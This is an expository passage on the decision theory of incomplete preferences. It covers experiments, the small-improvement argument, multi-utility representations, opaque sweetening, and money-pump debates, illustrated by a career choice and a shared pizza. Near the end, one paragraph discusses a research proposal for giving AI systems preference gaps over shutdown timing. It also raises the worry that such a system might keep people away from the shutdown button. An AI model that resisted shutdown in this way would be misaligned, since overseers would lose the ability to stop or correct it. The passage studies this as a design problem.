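The students randomised between the bets in 62.8 per cent of rounds. Of these rounds, 32.4 per cent fitted indifference, 37.5 per cent fitted hedging and 30.1 per cent fitted neither. The last figure is a lower bound on the share with incomplete preferences, since a student who can't rank the bets may still give answers that look like hedging.

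Comparing the students' bets on squares with their bets on rectangles is especially useful for telling indifference from a gap. The pair of squares and the pair of rectangles had almost exactly the same areas, and the students were about equally good at finding the larger shape in each. They valued both bets at exactly 50 per cent in half of the rounds with squares, but in only 18 per cent of those with rectangles. They gave a range for at least one bet in 32 per cent of the rounds with squares and 54 per cent of those with rectangles. The rectangles differed in both length and width, which seems to have made the bets harder to rank.

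*Motivating Mixtures* (Adeney, 2026) directly tested whether people want the mixtures they choose. The study recruited 900 people online and excluded 224, mostly for failing comprehension questions. In the first part, participants mixed pairs of money lotteries, either by moving a slider or by choosing between the same two lotteries ten times. In the second part, they divided the weight between one of the original lotteries and their own earlier mixture. Someone who strictly preferred the mixture should put all the weight on it. Someone who preferred one lottery but chose with some random error should lean the same way in both parts, so a participant who gave the first lottery 70 per cent should again favour it over the mixture.

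| Version of the experiment | Fits a strict taste for mixtures | Fits noisy choice | Fits neither |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slider | 14.8% | 75.7% | 20.2% |
| Ten repeated choices | 11.4% | 78.4% | 19.0% |
| Slider, told that the mixture would return | 23.7% | 75.7% | 18.4% |
| Random answers | 18.2% | 59.6% | 32.3% |

The percentages cover only cases where participants created a genuine mixture, and they add up to more than 100 because some answers fit two explanations. Adeney concludes that fewer than 15 per cent of observations fit a strict taste for mixtures, but that is true only of the first two versions. When participants knew that their mixtures would return, the share rose to 23.7 per cent, which is more than random answers would produce. Some people in the other versions may not have recognised their own mixtures.

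Noisy choice fits most of the data, but the test is easy to pass, since random answers would pass 59.6 per cent of the time. Adeney doesn't classify the answers that fit neither explanation, and suggests that many may come from people who were unsure of their preferences. Participants who couldn't decide could skip a question and accept an unknown mixture, but in the basic slider version they skipped only 8.7 per cent of the first-part questions. Answering is weak evidence of a clear preference, because people may prefer giving some answer to skipping. This may be partly why Adeney finds less sign of incomplete preferences than Halevy and colleagues, who inferred them from patterns of answers.

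An earlier experiment that Adeney reviews also suggests that not every mixture reflects a preference. Participants could mix a larger and a smaller sum of money, and more than 70 per cent of the mixtures they created gave the smaller sum some chance. Few people can have wanted a chance of getting less money, so error or confusion probably explains many of these mixtures.

Adeney's second part would also work as a test for the mother. Someone could repeatedly offer her a choice between tossing a coin and giving the treat to Abbie. If she tosses a coin only because she wavers between the children, she should have no lasting preference for the coin. If she wants the children to have equal chances, she should choose the coin every time.

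## A choice between two careers: neither preferring nor indifferent

The Toronto students who bet on rectangles often seemed unable to rank their two bets. People can have the same difficulty with much larger decisions. Doody's *Hard Choices Made Harder* gives the example of choosing between law school and a doctorate in philosophy. A successful lawyer has more money, higher status and holidays in Majorca, while a philosopher has more intellectual satisfaction, more independence and lazy mornings.

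Suppose Clara is choosing between careers in law and philosophy and is confident that she would succeed in either. She prefers neither. If her preferences were complete, she would have to be indifferent, like the donkey between its bales. A slightly higher salary in one career would then settle her choice, just as one more handful of hay would settle the donkey's. But it wouldn't, so she isn't indifferent and her preferences are incomplete.

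### The small-improvement argument

The law firm that wants to hire Clara now offers her another £1,000 a year. Her reaction shows that the careers were never tied:

1. Clara does not prefer law to philosophy, or philosophy to law.
2. She prefers law with the raise to law without it.
3. She does not prefer law with the raise to philosophy.
4. If she were indifferent between law and philosophy, her preference for the raise would require her to prefer law with the raise to philosophy.
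5. She doesn't, so she is not indifferent. She has a preferential gap.

Only step 4 uses transitivity, in the form that if x ≻ y and y ~ z, then x ≻ z. This follows from using transitivity of weak preference twice. Let L be law, L⁺ law with the raise, and P philosophy. If L⁺ ≻ L and L ~ P, then L⁺ ⪰ L and L ⪰ P, so L⁺ ⪰ P. If P ⪰ L⁺ were also true, then L ⪰ P and P ⪰ L⁺ would give L ⪰ L⁺, which contradicts Clara's preference for the raise. So L⁺ ≻ P.

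Doody treats this mixed principle as part of what indifference means. The corresponding principle for gaps is false. Clara can prefer L⁺ to L, have a gap between L and P, and still have a gap between L⁺ and P, though a large enough raise would close that gap.

Chang, in *Hard Choices*, justifies step 4 by the rule that equally good things can replace each other in any comparison. She traces the argument to the philosopher Ronald de Sousa, who published a version in 1974. Twenty years earlier, the statistician Leonard Savage had used similar comparisons to tell preference from indifference. Chang adds two precautions. The improvement must be big enough for Clara to be sure it is an improvement, because otherwise she may have failed to notice the difference. All the comparisons must also concern the same thing, so Clara cannot judge the raise only as money but the two careers as ways of life.

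Someone who thinks Clara was indifferent all along has to reject step 3. On that view, adding £1,000 a year to the salary of either career should make her choose it. Few people's career decisions seem to depend on so small a difference.

### Several utility functions instead of one

Clara's preferences are incomplete, so no single utility function can represent them. In *Utility Theory without the Completeness Axiom*, Aumann (1962) worked out how much of von Neumann and Morgenstern's theory still holds without completeness. In one of his examples, someone prefers cocoa to a lottery with a 75 per cent chance of coffee and a 25 per cent chance of tea. The person prefers the lottery if the chances are swapped, but is unwilling to name the exact odds at which the lottery and the cocoa would be equally good.

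In 2004 the economists Juan Dubra, Fabio Maccheroni and Efe Ok showed how to represent such preferences exactly, using a set of utility functions. Evren (2012), in *Scalarization Methods and Expected Multi-Utility Representations*, states their result. Under certain conditions on the agent's preferences, there is a set U of utility functions such that, for any lotteries p and q,

p ⪰ q if and only if p has at least as high an expected utility as q for every u in U.

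The agent prefers p to q when p scores at least as high as q on every function and higher on at least one. It is indifferent when p and q tie on every function. It has a preferential gap when p scores higher on one function and q scores higher on another.

Suppose Clara scores each career out of ten, first for money and security and then for intellectual satisfaction and freedom. Law gets (8, 4) and philosophy gets (4, 8). She thinks money and security deserve a weight w between 0.4 and 0.6, but she can't narrow it down further. A career with scores (x, y) has utility wx + (1 − w)y. We only need to check the two extreme weights, because if one career has at least as much utility as another at both, it also does at every weight in between.

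| Career | w = 0.4 | w = 0.5 | w = 0.6 | Clara's attitude |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Philosophy (4, 8) | 6.4 | 6 | 5.6 | |
| Law (6, 4) | 4.8 | 5 | 5.2 | Prefers philosophy |
| Law (8, 4) | 5.6 | 6 | 6.4 | Gap |
| Law (8.5, 4) | 5.8 | 6.25 | 6.7 | Gap |
| Law (10, 4) | 6.4 | 7 | 7.6 | Prefers law |

With a weight of 0.4, philosophy scores 6.4 and the original law career scores 5.6. With a weight of 0.6, these scores are reversed. A raise that lifts law to (8.5, 4) doesn't change which career scores higher at either weight. Clara starts to prefer law only when its first score reaches 10, and she would prefer philosophy if that score fell to 6⅔.

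She can still be indifferent between some options. Two law firms that both score (8, 4) tie however she weighs the two scores, so a slightly higher salary at one would be enough for her to choose it.

### How scores can be equal without indifference

A careers adviser who wanted a single number for each career might weight Clara's two scores evenly, which gives the average of her utilities at weights 0.4 and 0.6. If Clara prefers one option to another, the preferred option scores at least as high at both weights and higher at one of them, so its average is also higher.

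That makes the even-weight score a one-way score, which is a score s such that

if x ≻ y, then s(x) > s(y).

Aumann's version also gives equal numbers to any two options between which the agent is indifferent. In neither version can we infer the agent's preferences from the numbers. For example, the even-weight score gives law and philosophy 6 each, though Clara is not indifferent between them, and after the raise it gives law 6.25 and philosophy 6, though she does not prefer law. The proof that equal utility means indifference inferred x ⪰ y from u(x) ≥ u(y), which is invalid for a one-way score.

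The 6–6 tie also depends on the adviser's choice of weight. A weight of 0.45 gives another one-way score for the same preferences, with law at 5.8 and philosophy at 6.2. Nora's two tens could be a tie of this kind. If so, a friend who used slightly different weights would have given the two evenings different numbers.

A one-way score is still useful for making decisions because, as Evren explains, an agent that maximises one will never choose an option when it prefers another that is available. But the score doesn't show which other options the agent could reasonably have chosen. After the raise, an assistant that maximised the even-weight score for Clara would always choose law school for her, although she would be just as content with philosophy.

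A function from Dubra, Maccheroni and Ok's set need not be a one-way score. At (10, 4), Clara prefers law, but a weight of 0.4 gives both law and philosophy a score of 6.4. An assistant that used only this weight might therefore pick philosophy against her preference. Evren shows that such sets typically include functions that are not one-way scores, and identifies conditions under which every function in the set can be one.

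Aumann (1964) reported that one of the theorems in his original paper was false as stated. The theorem holds when a finite number of linear functions define the agent's preferences, as two functions do for Clara.

### Two sealed envelopes

Clara can neither prefer one of two careers nor be indifferent between them, yet still be indifferent between two lotteries over them. Suppose a fair coin flip determined which of two sealed envelopes contains the law offer and which the philosophy offer. With a weight of 0.4, each envelope has an expected utility of 1/2 × 5.6 + 1/2 × 6.4 = 6. With a weight of 0.6, it is also 6. The envelopes have equal expected utility under every utility function, so Clara is indifferent between them.

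Now suppose whichever offer is in the left envelope comes with a raise worth half a point. The left envelope is worth 6.2 with a weight of 0.4 and 6.3 with a weight of 0.6, so Clara should prefer it. Yet she knows she wouldn't prefer its contents if she could see inside both envelopes. If it contains law, she would be comparing (8.5, 4) with (4, 8), which is the gap she started with. If it contains philosophy, she would be comparing (4.5, 8) with (8, 4). Philosophy would then score 6.6 to law's 5.6 with a weight of 0.4, but 5.9 to law's 6.4 with a weight of 0.6.

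The philosopher Caspar Hare introduced this puzzle, known as opaque sweetening. Doody shows that it makes four plausible principles inconsistent for anyone who has gaps:

- An agent should be indifferent between options that offer the same outcomes with the same probabilities.
- An agent should prefer an option if it prefers that option's outcome however things turn out.
- If an agent prefers x to y and is indifferent between y and z, it should prefer x to z.
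- Nothing requires an agent to prefer an option if it knows that it would not prefer that option's actual outcome.

The first three principles together require Clara to take the envelope with the raise, while the last permits her to take either. Representing her by several utility functions means giving up the last principle. Its defenders reply that preferences between options should follow what the agent knows about their actual outcomes, and Clara knows that she neither prefers one envelope's actual contents to the other's nor is indifferent between them. Hare answers that anything she can say for the right envelope applies equally to the left, which also has the raise. Hare seems to have the better argument, because Clara has one reason to favour the left envelope and none to favour the right.

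### Ignorance, incomparability and parity

A gap is a fact about Clara's attitudes, and philosophers disagree about what explains such attitudes. Clara may have a definite weight for money and security but not know what it is. Her decision would then resemble the choice between two restaurants when someone has forgotten which is better. If she thinks her weight is equally likely to be 0.4 or 0.6, each career has an expected utility of 6, so she should be indifferent. The raise increases law's expected utility to 6.25, so she should then prefer law. If Clara understands this and still doesn't prefer law, uncertainty about her weight can't be the whole explanation.

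If she has a true weight but doesn't know it, she could also try to find it out. Whichever weight is correct, one of the careers is worth 6.4, so a summer in a law office that revealed her true weight would be worth up to 0.4. If she has no true weight, the summer might still change what she values, but it couldn't reveal a weight she already had.

Chang uses a choice of dessert to argue against ignorance as the explanation of hard choices. You taste a lemon sorbet and an apple pie, and neither tastes better to you. Whipped cream improves the pie, but the improved pie still doesn't taste better than the sorbet. You have tasted everything, and you are the authority on what tastes good to you now, so you don't seem to be missing any information. This is convincing for desserts, but Clara is much less of an authority on what twenty years of legal work would be like, and ignorance probably explains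 part of her difficulty. Chang replies that the dessert example shows some hard choices have another source, which may be present in choices between careers too.

Another explanation is that the careers' values have no common unit. Philosophers often call such values incommensurable, though the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Incommensurable Values* notes that they use the word in many ways. Chang points out that people can rank things without a common unit. Nobody can measure how much an apple pie and a lifetime achievement each contribute to a good life, but the achievement clearly contributes more.

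A stronger claim is that the careers are incomparable, meaning that no positive relation of value holds between them. Chang rejects this because she thinks people can choose rationally between careers, and it is hard to see what a rational choice between incomparable options could be based on. She proposes that the careers are on a par, which is a fourth way for two things to compare, besides the first being better, the second being better, and the two being equally good.

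Her argument for parity over incomparability starts with a philosophy career so dull and insecure that law is better for Clara. A series of small improvements turns that career into the one Clara is considering. If a single small step can't turn two comparable careers into incomparable ones, then law and the final philosophy career are comparable too. A critic can use Clara's numbers to object to that premise. Against law at (8, 4), a philosophy career at (4, 6.6) is worse on every weight, but one at (4, 6.7) is better with a weight of 0.4, so one small step does end her preference for law. A defender of parity will say that the careers are on a par from that point on, a defender of incomparability will say that they can no longer be compared, and the numbers are consistent with both views.

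The two views differ more in their advice. If the careers are incomparable, Clara can apparently do no better than pick one, as the donkey does. Chang thinks that when Clara's existing reasons run out, she can commit to a career, which gives her a new reason to pursue it. In the example, committing to philosophy might amount to settling on a weight of 0.4, after which she would prefer philosophy by 6.4 to 5.6. Commitment can do this only when her other reasons have left the choice open, so it couldn't justify a plainly worse career.

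### Vagueness and permissible rankings

"Better" may also be a vague word, like "bald". There may be no sharp line between the salaries at which law is worse than philosophy and those at which it is better, and Clara's offer may be a borderline case. Espinoza, in *The small improvement argument* (2008), objects that the argument can't distinguish incomparability from this sort of vagueness. Chang accepts that the argument alone is consistent with vagueness, but offers a separate reason to doubt that vagueness explains hard choices. We can settle a borderline case of baldness by stipulating that the man counts as bald, but if we stipulated that law counts as better, Clara would still wonder how the careers really compare.

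Dorr, Nebel and Zuehl reject both incomparability and parity in *The case for comparability*. They argue that of any two things that are good at all, one must be at least as good as the other, because every comparative in natural language works this way. Law would then be better than philosophy, worse or exactly as good, and Clara's difficulty would have to come from vagueness or ignorance. But their claim is about the meaning of words like "better", not about preferences, so Clara may have no preference between the careers even if one is better.

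In *Degrees of commensurability and the repugnant conclusion* (2021), Hájek and Rabinowicz model comparisons of value with a class of permissible preference orderings, meaning those a reasonable person could have. One career is better than another if every permissible ordering ranks it higher. If the orderings conflict, the career is closer to being better when a larger share of them rank it higher.

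Suppose every weight from 0.4 to 0.6 is permissible and the weights are evenly spread. Law at (8, 4) ranks above philosophy on half of them, law at (8.5, 4) on about 65 per cent, and law at (9.5, 4) on about 89 per cent. Clara can therefore consider the raise relevant to her decision even though it doesn't give her a preference, because it brings law closer to being better.

However, "almost better" can run in cycles, so it is not a safe substitute for "better". Suppose there are 100 careers in a list and 100 permissible orderings. Each ordering starts at a different career, continues down the list, and then returns to the top for the careers it skipped. Every career ranks above the next one on the list in 99 of the orderings, and the last ranks above the first in 99. An agent that always moved to an almost better career would keep switching forever. Arrhenius and Stefánsson (2024), in *Incommensurability,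 the sequence argument, and the Pareto principle*, regard degrees as a step forward, but argue that using them to escape a well-known paradox about the value of large populations has a serious drawback.

### Telling a gap from indifference

Taking the law job wouldn't show whether Clara has a gap in her preferences. Eliaz and Ok (2006), in *Indifference or indecisiveness?*, showed that a person's choices from several menus can be more informative than a single choice.

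Suppose Clara would accept either job when her only options are law and philosophy. A law firm then offers her a second, better-paid law job. She prefers it to the original law job, so she would no longer accept the original. If she was indifferent between the original law job and philosophy, she should now reject philosophy too. If she had a gap, meaning she neither preferred one nor was indifferent, she can still accept philosophy. So an agent that is indifferent between two options accepts both or rejects both whenever both are available. An agent reveals a gap when it accepts philosophy and rejects law from one menu, but accepts law from another menu that also contains philosophy.

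The criterion relies on an assumption called regularity. Whenever an agent can't rank two options, there must be a third that is better or worse than one of them but that the agent can't rank against the other. For Clara, the better-paid law job is that third option. Without such an option, being unable to rank two options would look just like indifference. *Regular preorders and behavioral indifference* (2016) shows that regularity places no further restriction on an agent's choices, so we can't tell from those choices whether the assumption is true.

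Another way to detect gaps is to let people postpone a decision. Costa-Gomes, Cueva and colleagues (2022), in *Choice, deferral, and consistency*, retell a story about the economist Thomas Schelling, who went to buy an encyclopedia, found two attractive ones and bought neither, though he would happily have bought either if it had been the only one in the shop. Someone like Schelling chooses only when one option is at least as good as all the others, and otherwise waits. The table shows what Clara would accept if she were indifferent, if she had a gap and took any option unless she preferred another on the menu, and if she had a gap and behaved like Schelling.

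| Menu | Indifferent | Gap, takes any unbeaten option | Gap, waits like Schelling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Law, philosophy | Either | Either | Waits |
| Better-paid law, philosophy | Better-paid law | Either | Waits |
| Law, better-paid law, philosophy | Better-paid law | Better-paid law or philosophy | Waits |

Costa-Gomes and colleagues tested people's willingness to postpone choosing among five similarly priced headsets. Some had well-known brand names, and others had better features. Participants saw 26 menus of two to five headsets. Some participants had to choose every time, while others could postpone, and lost £1 or 50p if they had postponed on the menu that determined their prize. Those who were free to postpone generally made more consistent choices. Some improvement is to be expected, since a person who skips a menu makes fewer choices that could conflict. It is more telling that,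 for most participants who sometimes postponed, Schelling's rule with incomplete preferences explained their behaviour better than utility maximisation did. The participants who sometimes postponed also scored higher on a questionnaire about indecisiveness.

Costa-Gomes and colleagues accept that waiting alone can't show that someone's preferences are incomplete. In the first experiment, participants could try on the headsets before making their final choice, so they may have postponed it to learn more. In the second, they got no new information, but they might still have wanted to avoid the effort of deciding.

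Gerasimou (2026) combined both methods in *Eliciting and Distinguishing Between Weak and Incomplete Preferences*. In the experiment, 282 people saw 50 menus, each with two to four pairs of gift cards. Every pair was worth £20, and the cards were for places such as supermarkets, coffee shops and restaurants. Participants could select several pairs from a menu. Half had to select at least one pair each time, and the other half could postpone at a small expected cost. At the end, each participant received a pair from one randomly drawn menu. Those who had selected everything on that menu got a pair at random, and the others made a final choice from it.

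Participants could select several options because forcing a single choice would hide both indifference and gaps. Gerasimou compared each person's 50 decisions with the three patterns in the table. About 55 per cent of participants fitted one of them well. Utility maximisation was the best explanation for 33 per cent, and one of the two patterns with incomplete preferences was the best for 22 per cent. Many people in the second group had both gaps and indifferences, and their choices often distinguished the two as the theory predicts. No earlier experiment had documented this. The remaining 45 per cent fitted none of the patterns well, and the experiment doesn't show whether they had gaps, made mistakes or followed some other rule.

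Inconsistent choices are weaker evidence, because someone who takes law on Monday and philosophy on Tuesday may just be indifferent. *Learning to Maximize Ordinal and Expected Utility, and the Indifference Hypothesis* (Dohmen and Gerasimou, 2025) examined this possibility with 308 people in Britain and Germany, who saw the same 15 menus of money lotteries five times. They received no feedback and could postpone any decision at a small expected cost. About a quarter made all 75 decisions consistently with utility maximisation. About half of these people revealed at least one indifference, so some of their apparent reversals were consistent with complete preferences.

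Other inconsistencies disappeared with practice. In the last round, 57.5 per cent of participants chose as utility maximisers with strict preferences would, nearly twice as many as in the first. Participants rarely postponed, and did so mainly when the lotteries were complicated or none was clearly better than the rest. Some of what first looks like a gap may be unfamiliarity with the options, which people can overcome by thinking about them again. This may be harder for Clara, because her careers differ in more ways than lotteries with three possible sums of money do, and she can't practise the decision five times.

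## Two people sharing a pizza: whether gaps in preference cost the agent anything

Clara has lost nothing so far by being unable to rank her two careers, since she would be content with either. But this gap in her preferences might harm her when she makes a series of choices or has to compare lotteries. If it did, she would have a reason to fill the gap, even though comparing the careers gives her none.

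Wentworth and Lorell (2023), in *Why Not Subagents?*, argue that gaps are costly, and use themselves as the example. John and David are choosing a pizza to share, and give the toppings these utilities:

| Topping | David | John |
|---|---|---|
| Cheese | 0 | 0 |
| Mushroom | 1 | 2 |
| Pepperoni | 2 | 3 |
| Anchovy | 3 | 1 |
| Sausage | 4 | 4 |

David and John start with one pizza and receive several offers to swap it for another. They swap only if both prefer the new one, so as a pair they have a preference only where their rankings agree. Both prefer pepperoni to mushroom. But the pair has a gap between anchovy and each of those toppings, because David likes anchovy more than either and John likes it less than either. Clara's two extreme weights produced her gap in the same way.

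### Why a gap is not equal utility

Someone might try to give the pair a single utility function by treating "no preference" as "same utility". This leads to a contradiction:

1. The pair has no preference between mushroom and anchovy, so u(mushroom) = u(anchovy).
2. The pair has no preference between anchovy and pepperoni, so u(anchovy) = u(pepperoni).
3. So u(mushroom) = u(pepperoni).
4. But John and David both prefer pepperoni to mushroom, so u(pepperoni) > u(mushroom).

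Pepperoni plays the same role here as the raise in the small-improvement argument. Wentworth and Lorell call preferences strongly incomplete when they contain a trio like this, in which the agent prefers one option to another but has no preference between either of them and the third. They argue that without such a trio, a utility function can represent the preferences.

### Trading away a veto

If the pair has a mushroom pizza and someone offers anchovy, John vetoes the swap. If they have anchovy and someone offers pepperoni, David vetoes it. Yet the two swaps together would take them from mushroom to pepperoni, and both prefer pepperoni. So they sign a contract in which John promises to stop vetoing swaps from mushroom to anchovy, and David promises to stop vetoing swaps from anchovy to pepperoni. The pair now has a complete ranking, from best to worst: sausage, pepperoni, anchovy, mushroom,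 cheese.

Whether David benefits depends on how often each swap comes up. If the pair could often swap anchovy for pepperoni but rarely mushroom for anchovy, he would give up many anchovy pizzas and get few in return. Wentworth and Lorell solve this by randomising the contract. When John and David sign, a random draw determines whether each promise takes effect. They set the probabilities so that their chance of ending up with anchovy stays the same. The contract then only moves some probability from mushroom to pepperoni.

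Suppose they start with cheese and receive three offers, each equally likely to be any of the five toppings. In the randomised contract below, John's promise always takes effect and David's does with probability 7/9.

| | Cheese | Mushroom | Anchovy | Pepperoni | Sausage | David's expected utility | John's expected utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No contract | 0.8% | 10.4% | 16.8% | 23.2% | 48.8% | 3.024 | 3.024 |
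| Simple contract | 0.8% | 5.6% | 15.2% | 29.6% | 48.8% | 3.056 | 3.104 |
| Randomised contract | 0.8% | 5.6% | 16.8% | 28.0% | 48.8% | 3.072 | 3.072 |

The simple contract helps both, but John gains more than twice as much as David. The randomised contract keeps anchovy at 16.8 per cent and gives each an extra 0.048.

Wentworth argued that an agent with gaps in its preferences need not lose anything. Four years later, he and Lorell concluded that an agent with strongly incomplete preferences has an incentive to complete them, and that this incentive disappears only once the agent maximises a utility function.

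The argument is presented as a sketch, with several assumptions acknowledged. John and David look ahead when they sign the contract but not when they trade. This may be realistic if a designer, or evolution, sets an agent's preferences in advance and the agent then follows them. If John and David also looked ahead while trading, they would value a pizza partly for what they could swap it for. Mushroom might be valuable if many vegetarians were offering sausage pizzas for it, but it would lose that value as time ran out, or if there turned out to be fewer vegetarians than expected. The contract would then have to be a policy that allowed for such changes. John and David must also expect the same offers. If they disagree, there may be no probabilities that both find attractive, although bets between them might help.

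### Losing through a series of swaps

John and David miss out because they refuse too many swaps, but an agent can also lose by accepting too many. Suppose the pair now agree to any swap unless they prefer their current pizza. They swap pepperoni for anchovy, then anchovy for mushroom. They had no preference against either swap, yet they both like the mushroom pizza less than the pepperoni they started with. A trader could then charge them ten cents to swap the mushroom for pepperoni, and repeat the cycle.

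Philosophers call this a money pump. *Money-Pump Arguments* (Gustafsson 2022) uses money pumps to defend every axiom of expected utility theory, including completeness. Money pumps are less effective against gaps in preference than against cyclic preferences. In Arbital's *Coherent decisions imply consistent utilities*, someone with cyclic preferences among three toppings keeps swapping because they prefer every swap. John and David can stop at two points, because they have no preference for swapping pepperoni for anchovy or anchovy for mushroom. *Stochastic Dominance for Incomplete Preferences* (Francis and Gustafsson 2025) acknowledges that money pumps for incomplete preferences need more assumptions than the best ones for cyclic preferences.

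### Refusing what is worse than an earlier option

Thornley (2023) replies in *There are no coherence theorems* that an agent with gaps in its preferences can protect itself by never choosing an option worse than one it has already turned down. If John and David follow this policy, they can swap pepperoni for anchovy, but must then refuse mushroom, because they gave up pepperoni, which they prefer to mushroom. The policy never makes them act against a preference, since they don't prefer mushroom to anchovy.

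It does require them to remember what they have turned down, so what they may do no longer depends only on their current options. A pair that started with anchovy may accept mushroom, while a pair that gave up pepperoni to get anchovy may not, even though both pairs have the same pizza and the same tastes. Someone who saw only the refusal might think the second pair preferred anchovy to mushroom.

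The policy also doesn't prevent missed gains. Suppose the pair has mushroom and will have a chance to swap it for anchovy, and then the anchovy for pepperoni. If John vetoes the first swap, they keep a pizza that both like less than pepperoni, but they haven't broken the rule.

Petersen (2023), in *Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences*, avoids this by having the agent choose between whole plans. The agent rules out any plan that is worse than another available plan, and picks from the rest. John and David have plans that end with mushroom, anchovy or pepperoni. They rule out mushroom because pepperoni is better, and can then pick anchovy or pepperoni without ranking them. Petersen proves that an agent following this rule never accepts a sure loss or misses a sure gain, and extends the result to a wide range of uncertain cases.

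Petersen illustrates the rule with a hungry and thirsty mule that can't rank hay and water. Once it sets off towards the hay, we can predict what it will do, but it doesn't prefer hay and might equally have gone to the water. Wentworth later objected that the rule only makes the agent complete its preferences at the start, because once it has picked a plan it behaves as if they were complete. Petersen replied that the agent might pick differently if it faced the same options again, so its pick doesn't reveal a preference. This seems right about the agent's preferences, but Wentworth was mainly concerned with behaviour. Thornley had proposed giving AI systems preference gaps between outcomes in which they are shut down at different times, so that they would have no reason to interfere with the shutdown button. A system that picked a plan arbitrarily and then kept people away from the button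 would defeat the purpose. Petersen agrees that gaps alone are not enough, and notes that Thornley's proposal includes further requirements.

Unforeseen options can also force an agent to act as if it had closed a gap, because it may have to refuse something worse than an option it could have had earlier. Petersen proves a limit on this effect. If the options divide into groups, so that the agent can rank any two options in the same group but none from different groups, it can still choose arbitrarily among at least as many options as there are groups. Neither John and David's pizzas nor Clara's careers divide this way, so the limit doesn't apply to their gaps. John and David rank sausage above both mushroom and anchovy but can't rank those two against each other, and a large enough raise would make Clara prefer law.

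### When the chances favour an option but no state does

Gaps also cause trouble in a single choice under risk. Consider Clara's two sealed envelopes again, with a coin toss determining their contents:

| | Heads | Tails |
|---|---|---|
| Left envelope | Law with the raise | Philosophy with the raise |
| Right envelope | Philosophy | Law |

The left envelope stochastically dominates the right because it offers the same chance of each career, plus a raise. But however the coin lands, Clara has no preference between what the two envelopes contain.

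Bales, Cohen and Handfield, in *Decision theory for agents with incomplete preferences* (2014), defend taking either envelope. Their principle, Competitiveness, permits an option if its outcome is no worse than the alternatives in every possible state of the world. Schoenfield, in *Decision Making in the Face of Parity* (2014), reaches a similar conclusion about a donor who must drive either east or west to deliver money to a charity. One direction leads to a meals programme and the other to an arts programme, but she has forgotten which is which, and she considers neither donation better. If she drives east, she can also give a traveller a lift. Schoenfield thinks she may still drive west, because she is certain that neither direction will lead to a better result than the other. Schoenfield says that a theory requiring her to drive east has an "expected-value fetish".

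Hare's case for the left envelope was that the raise counts in its favour and nothing counts in favour of the right. Bales and colleagues object that we can't always count the parts of an outcome separately. In their example, a charity offers two boxes to someone who has lost everything in a fire, and a coin toss determines what the boxes contain. On heads, both contain a suit, and the left also has a voucher for a casual clothes shop while the right has one for a suit shop. On tails, the vouchers are swapped and neither box contains a suit. The right box also contains a dollar either way. This person wants a suit together with casual clothes far more than any other combination. The boxes offer the same chances of each voucher and of a suit, and only the right one has a dollar, but the left is clearly the better choice because only it can provide that combination.

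This example shows that the dollar alone doesn't settle which option to choose, but the example doesn't support choosing the right envelope. Clara's envelopes match in their whole outcomes, since for each career in the right envelope, the left offers an equal chance of the same career with a raise. The two boxes don't match in this way, because only the left box offers a chance of the winning combination.

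Bales and colleagues also object that Hare's theory requires Clara to take the left envelope only when the chances are equal. If a die gave the left envelope a 1/6 chance of containing law and a 5/6 chance of containing philosophy, and the right the reverse, the theory would permit her to take either. But this seems reasonable, because she would then be choosing between a probable career in philosophy and a probable career in law, which is close to the gap in preference she started with.

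Francis and Gustafsson give a more direct argument for the left envelope. They add an outcome that is worse than both careers in every respect, such as a miserable job, and consider gambles over three equally likely states:

| Gamble | State 1 | State 2 | State 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| G₁ | Law | Philosophy | Miserable job |
| G₂ | Miserable job | Philosophy | Law |
| G₃ | Philosophy | Miserable job | Law |
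| G₄ | Philosophy | Law | Miserable job |

1. Each gamble turns into the next when the miserable job and one of the careers trade places. Clara can rank the miserable job against either career, so she shouldn't care which of two equally likely states each falls in.
2. The sure-thing principle says that she can ignore any state in which two gambles have the same outcome. She is therefore indifferent between each gamble and the next and, by transitivity, between G₁ and G₄.
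3. G₁ and G₄ both give her the miserable job in state 3. Ignoring that state, she is indifferent between law in state 1 with philosophy in state 2, and the reverse.
4. So she is indifferent between the right envelope and a reversed one, with law on heads and philosophy on tails. The left envelope beats the reversed one by a raise however the coin lands, so she should prefer it to the right one.

To keep Competitiveness, Bales and colleagues must give up transitivity, the sure-thing principle, or the idea that Clara can ignore which state is which even when she can rank the outcomes. Those who favour the left envelope have to give up only Competitiveness, and with it Schoenfield's view that Clara may rely on how she would compare the actual outcomes. Francis and Gustafsson show that this view needs restricting anyway. Suppose one bet on a fair coin pays a larger prize on heads and a smaller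 one on tails, and another pays the reverse. Clara should be indifferent between the bets now, even though she knows she will prefer one result to the other once the coin has landed.

### A game whose prizes are no better than nothing

Lederman describes a harder case in *Of marbles and matchsticks*. Mira loves marbles and matchsticks for different reasons. Each extra marble is worth as much to her as the last, and the same is true of matchsticks. She neither likes nor dislikes risk. If someone offers her four matchsticks for two marbles, or four marbles for two matchsticks, she has no preference between accepting and refusing. In the Hard Game, a fair coin decides which of these two trades she makes.

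Mira would gain one marble and one matchstick on average, and she would gladly accept that as a sure gain. But she doesn't prefer either result of the game to what she has. Under a principle that Lederman calls Negative Dominance, an agent should prefer one gamble to another only if it prefers some prize of the first to some prize of the second, so Mira shouldn't prefer the game.

Two other plausible principles require her to prefer the game. One is independence. The other says that a gamble affecting only her marbles, or only her matchsticks, is exactly as good for her as its average result. Writing prizes as (matchsticks, marbles), the argument goes as follows:

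1. A coin toss to win or lose four matchsticks averages zero, so Mira finds it exactly as good as keeping what she has. The same is true of a toss for four marbles.
2. By independence, so is a roll of a four-sided die with the prizes (4, 0), (−4, 0), (0, 4) and (0, −4).
3. Add four marbles to the second prize and four matchsticks to the last. The prizes are now (4, 0), (−4, 4), (0, 4) and (4, −4), so Mira must prefer the roll to what she has.
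4. The prizes (−4, 4) and (0, 4) differ only in matchsticks, so she can replace both with their average, (−2, 4). Similarly, she can replace (4, 0) and (4, −4) with (4, −2).
5. This leaves an even chance of (−2, 4) and (4, −2), which is the Hard Game. So she must prefer the Hard Game to what she has.

Clara's envelopes don't raise this problem, because she prefers some prizes in the left envelope to some in the right. For example, she prefers law with the raise to law without it. Someone who would take the left envelope can therefore still accept Negative Dominance.

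Lederman also uses Mira to argue against Competitiveness. Suppose she can choose between two bets on a coin toss. In one, she loses four matchsticks on heads and wins four on tails, and in the other, she loses two marbles on heads and wins four on tails. Whichever way the coin lands, she can't rank the two bets' results, so Competitiveness permits her to take the matchstick bet, even though it is worth nothing to her and the marble bet is worth as much to her as a free marble.

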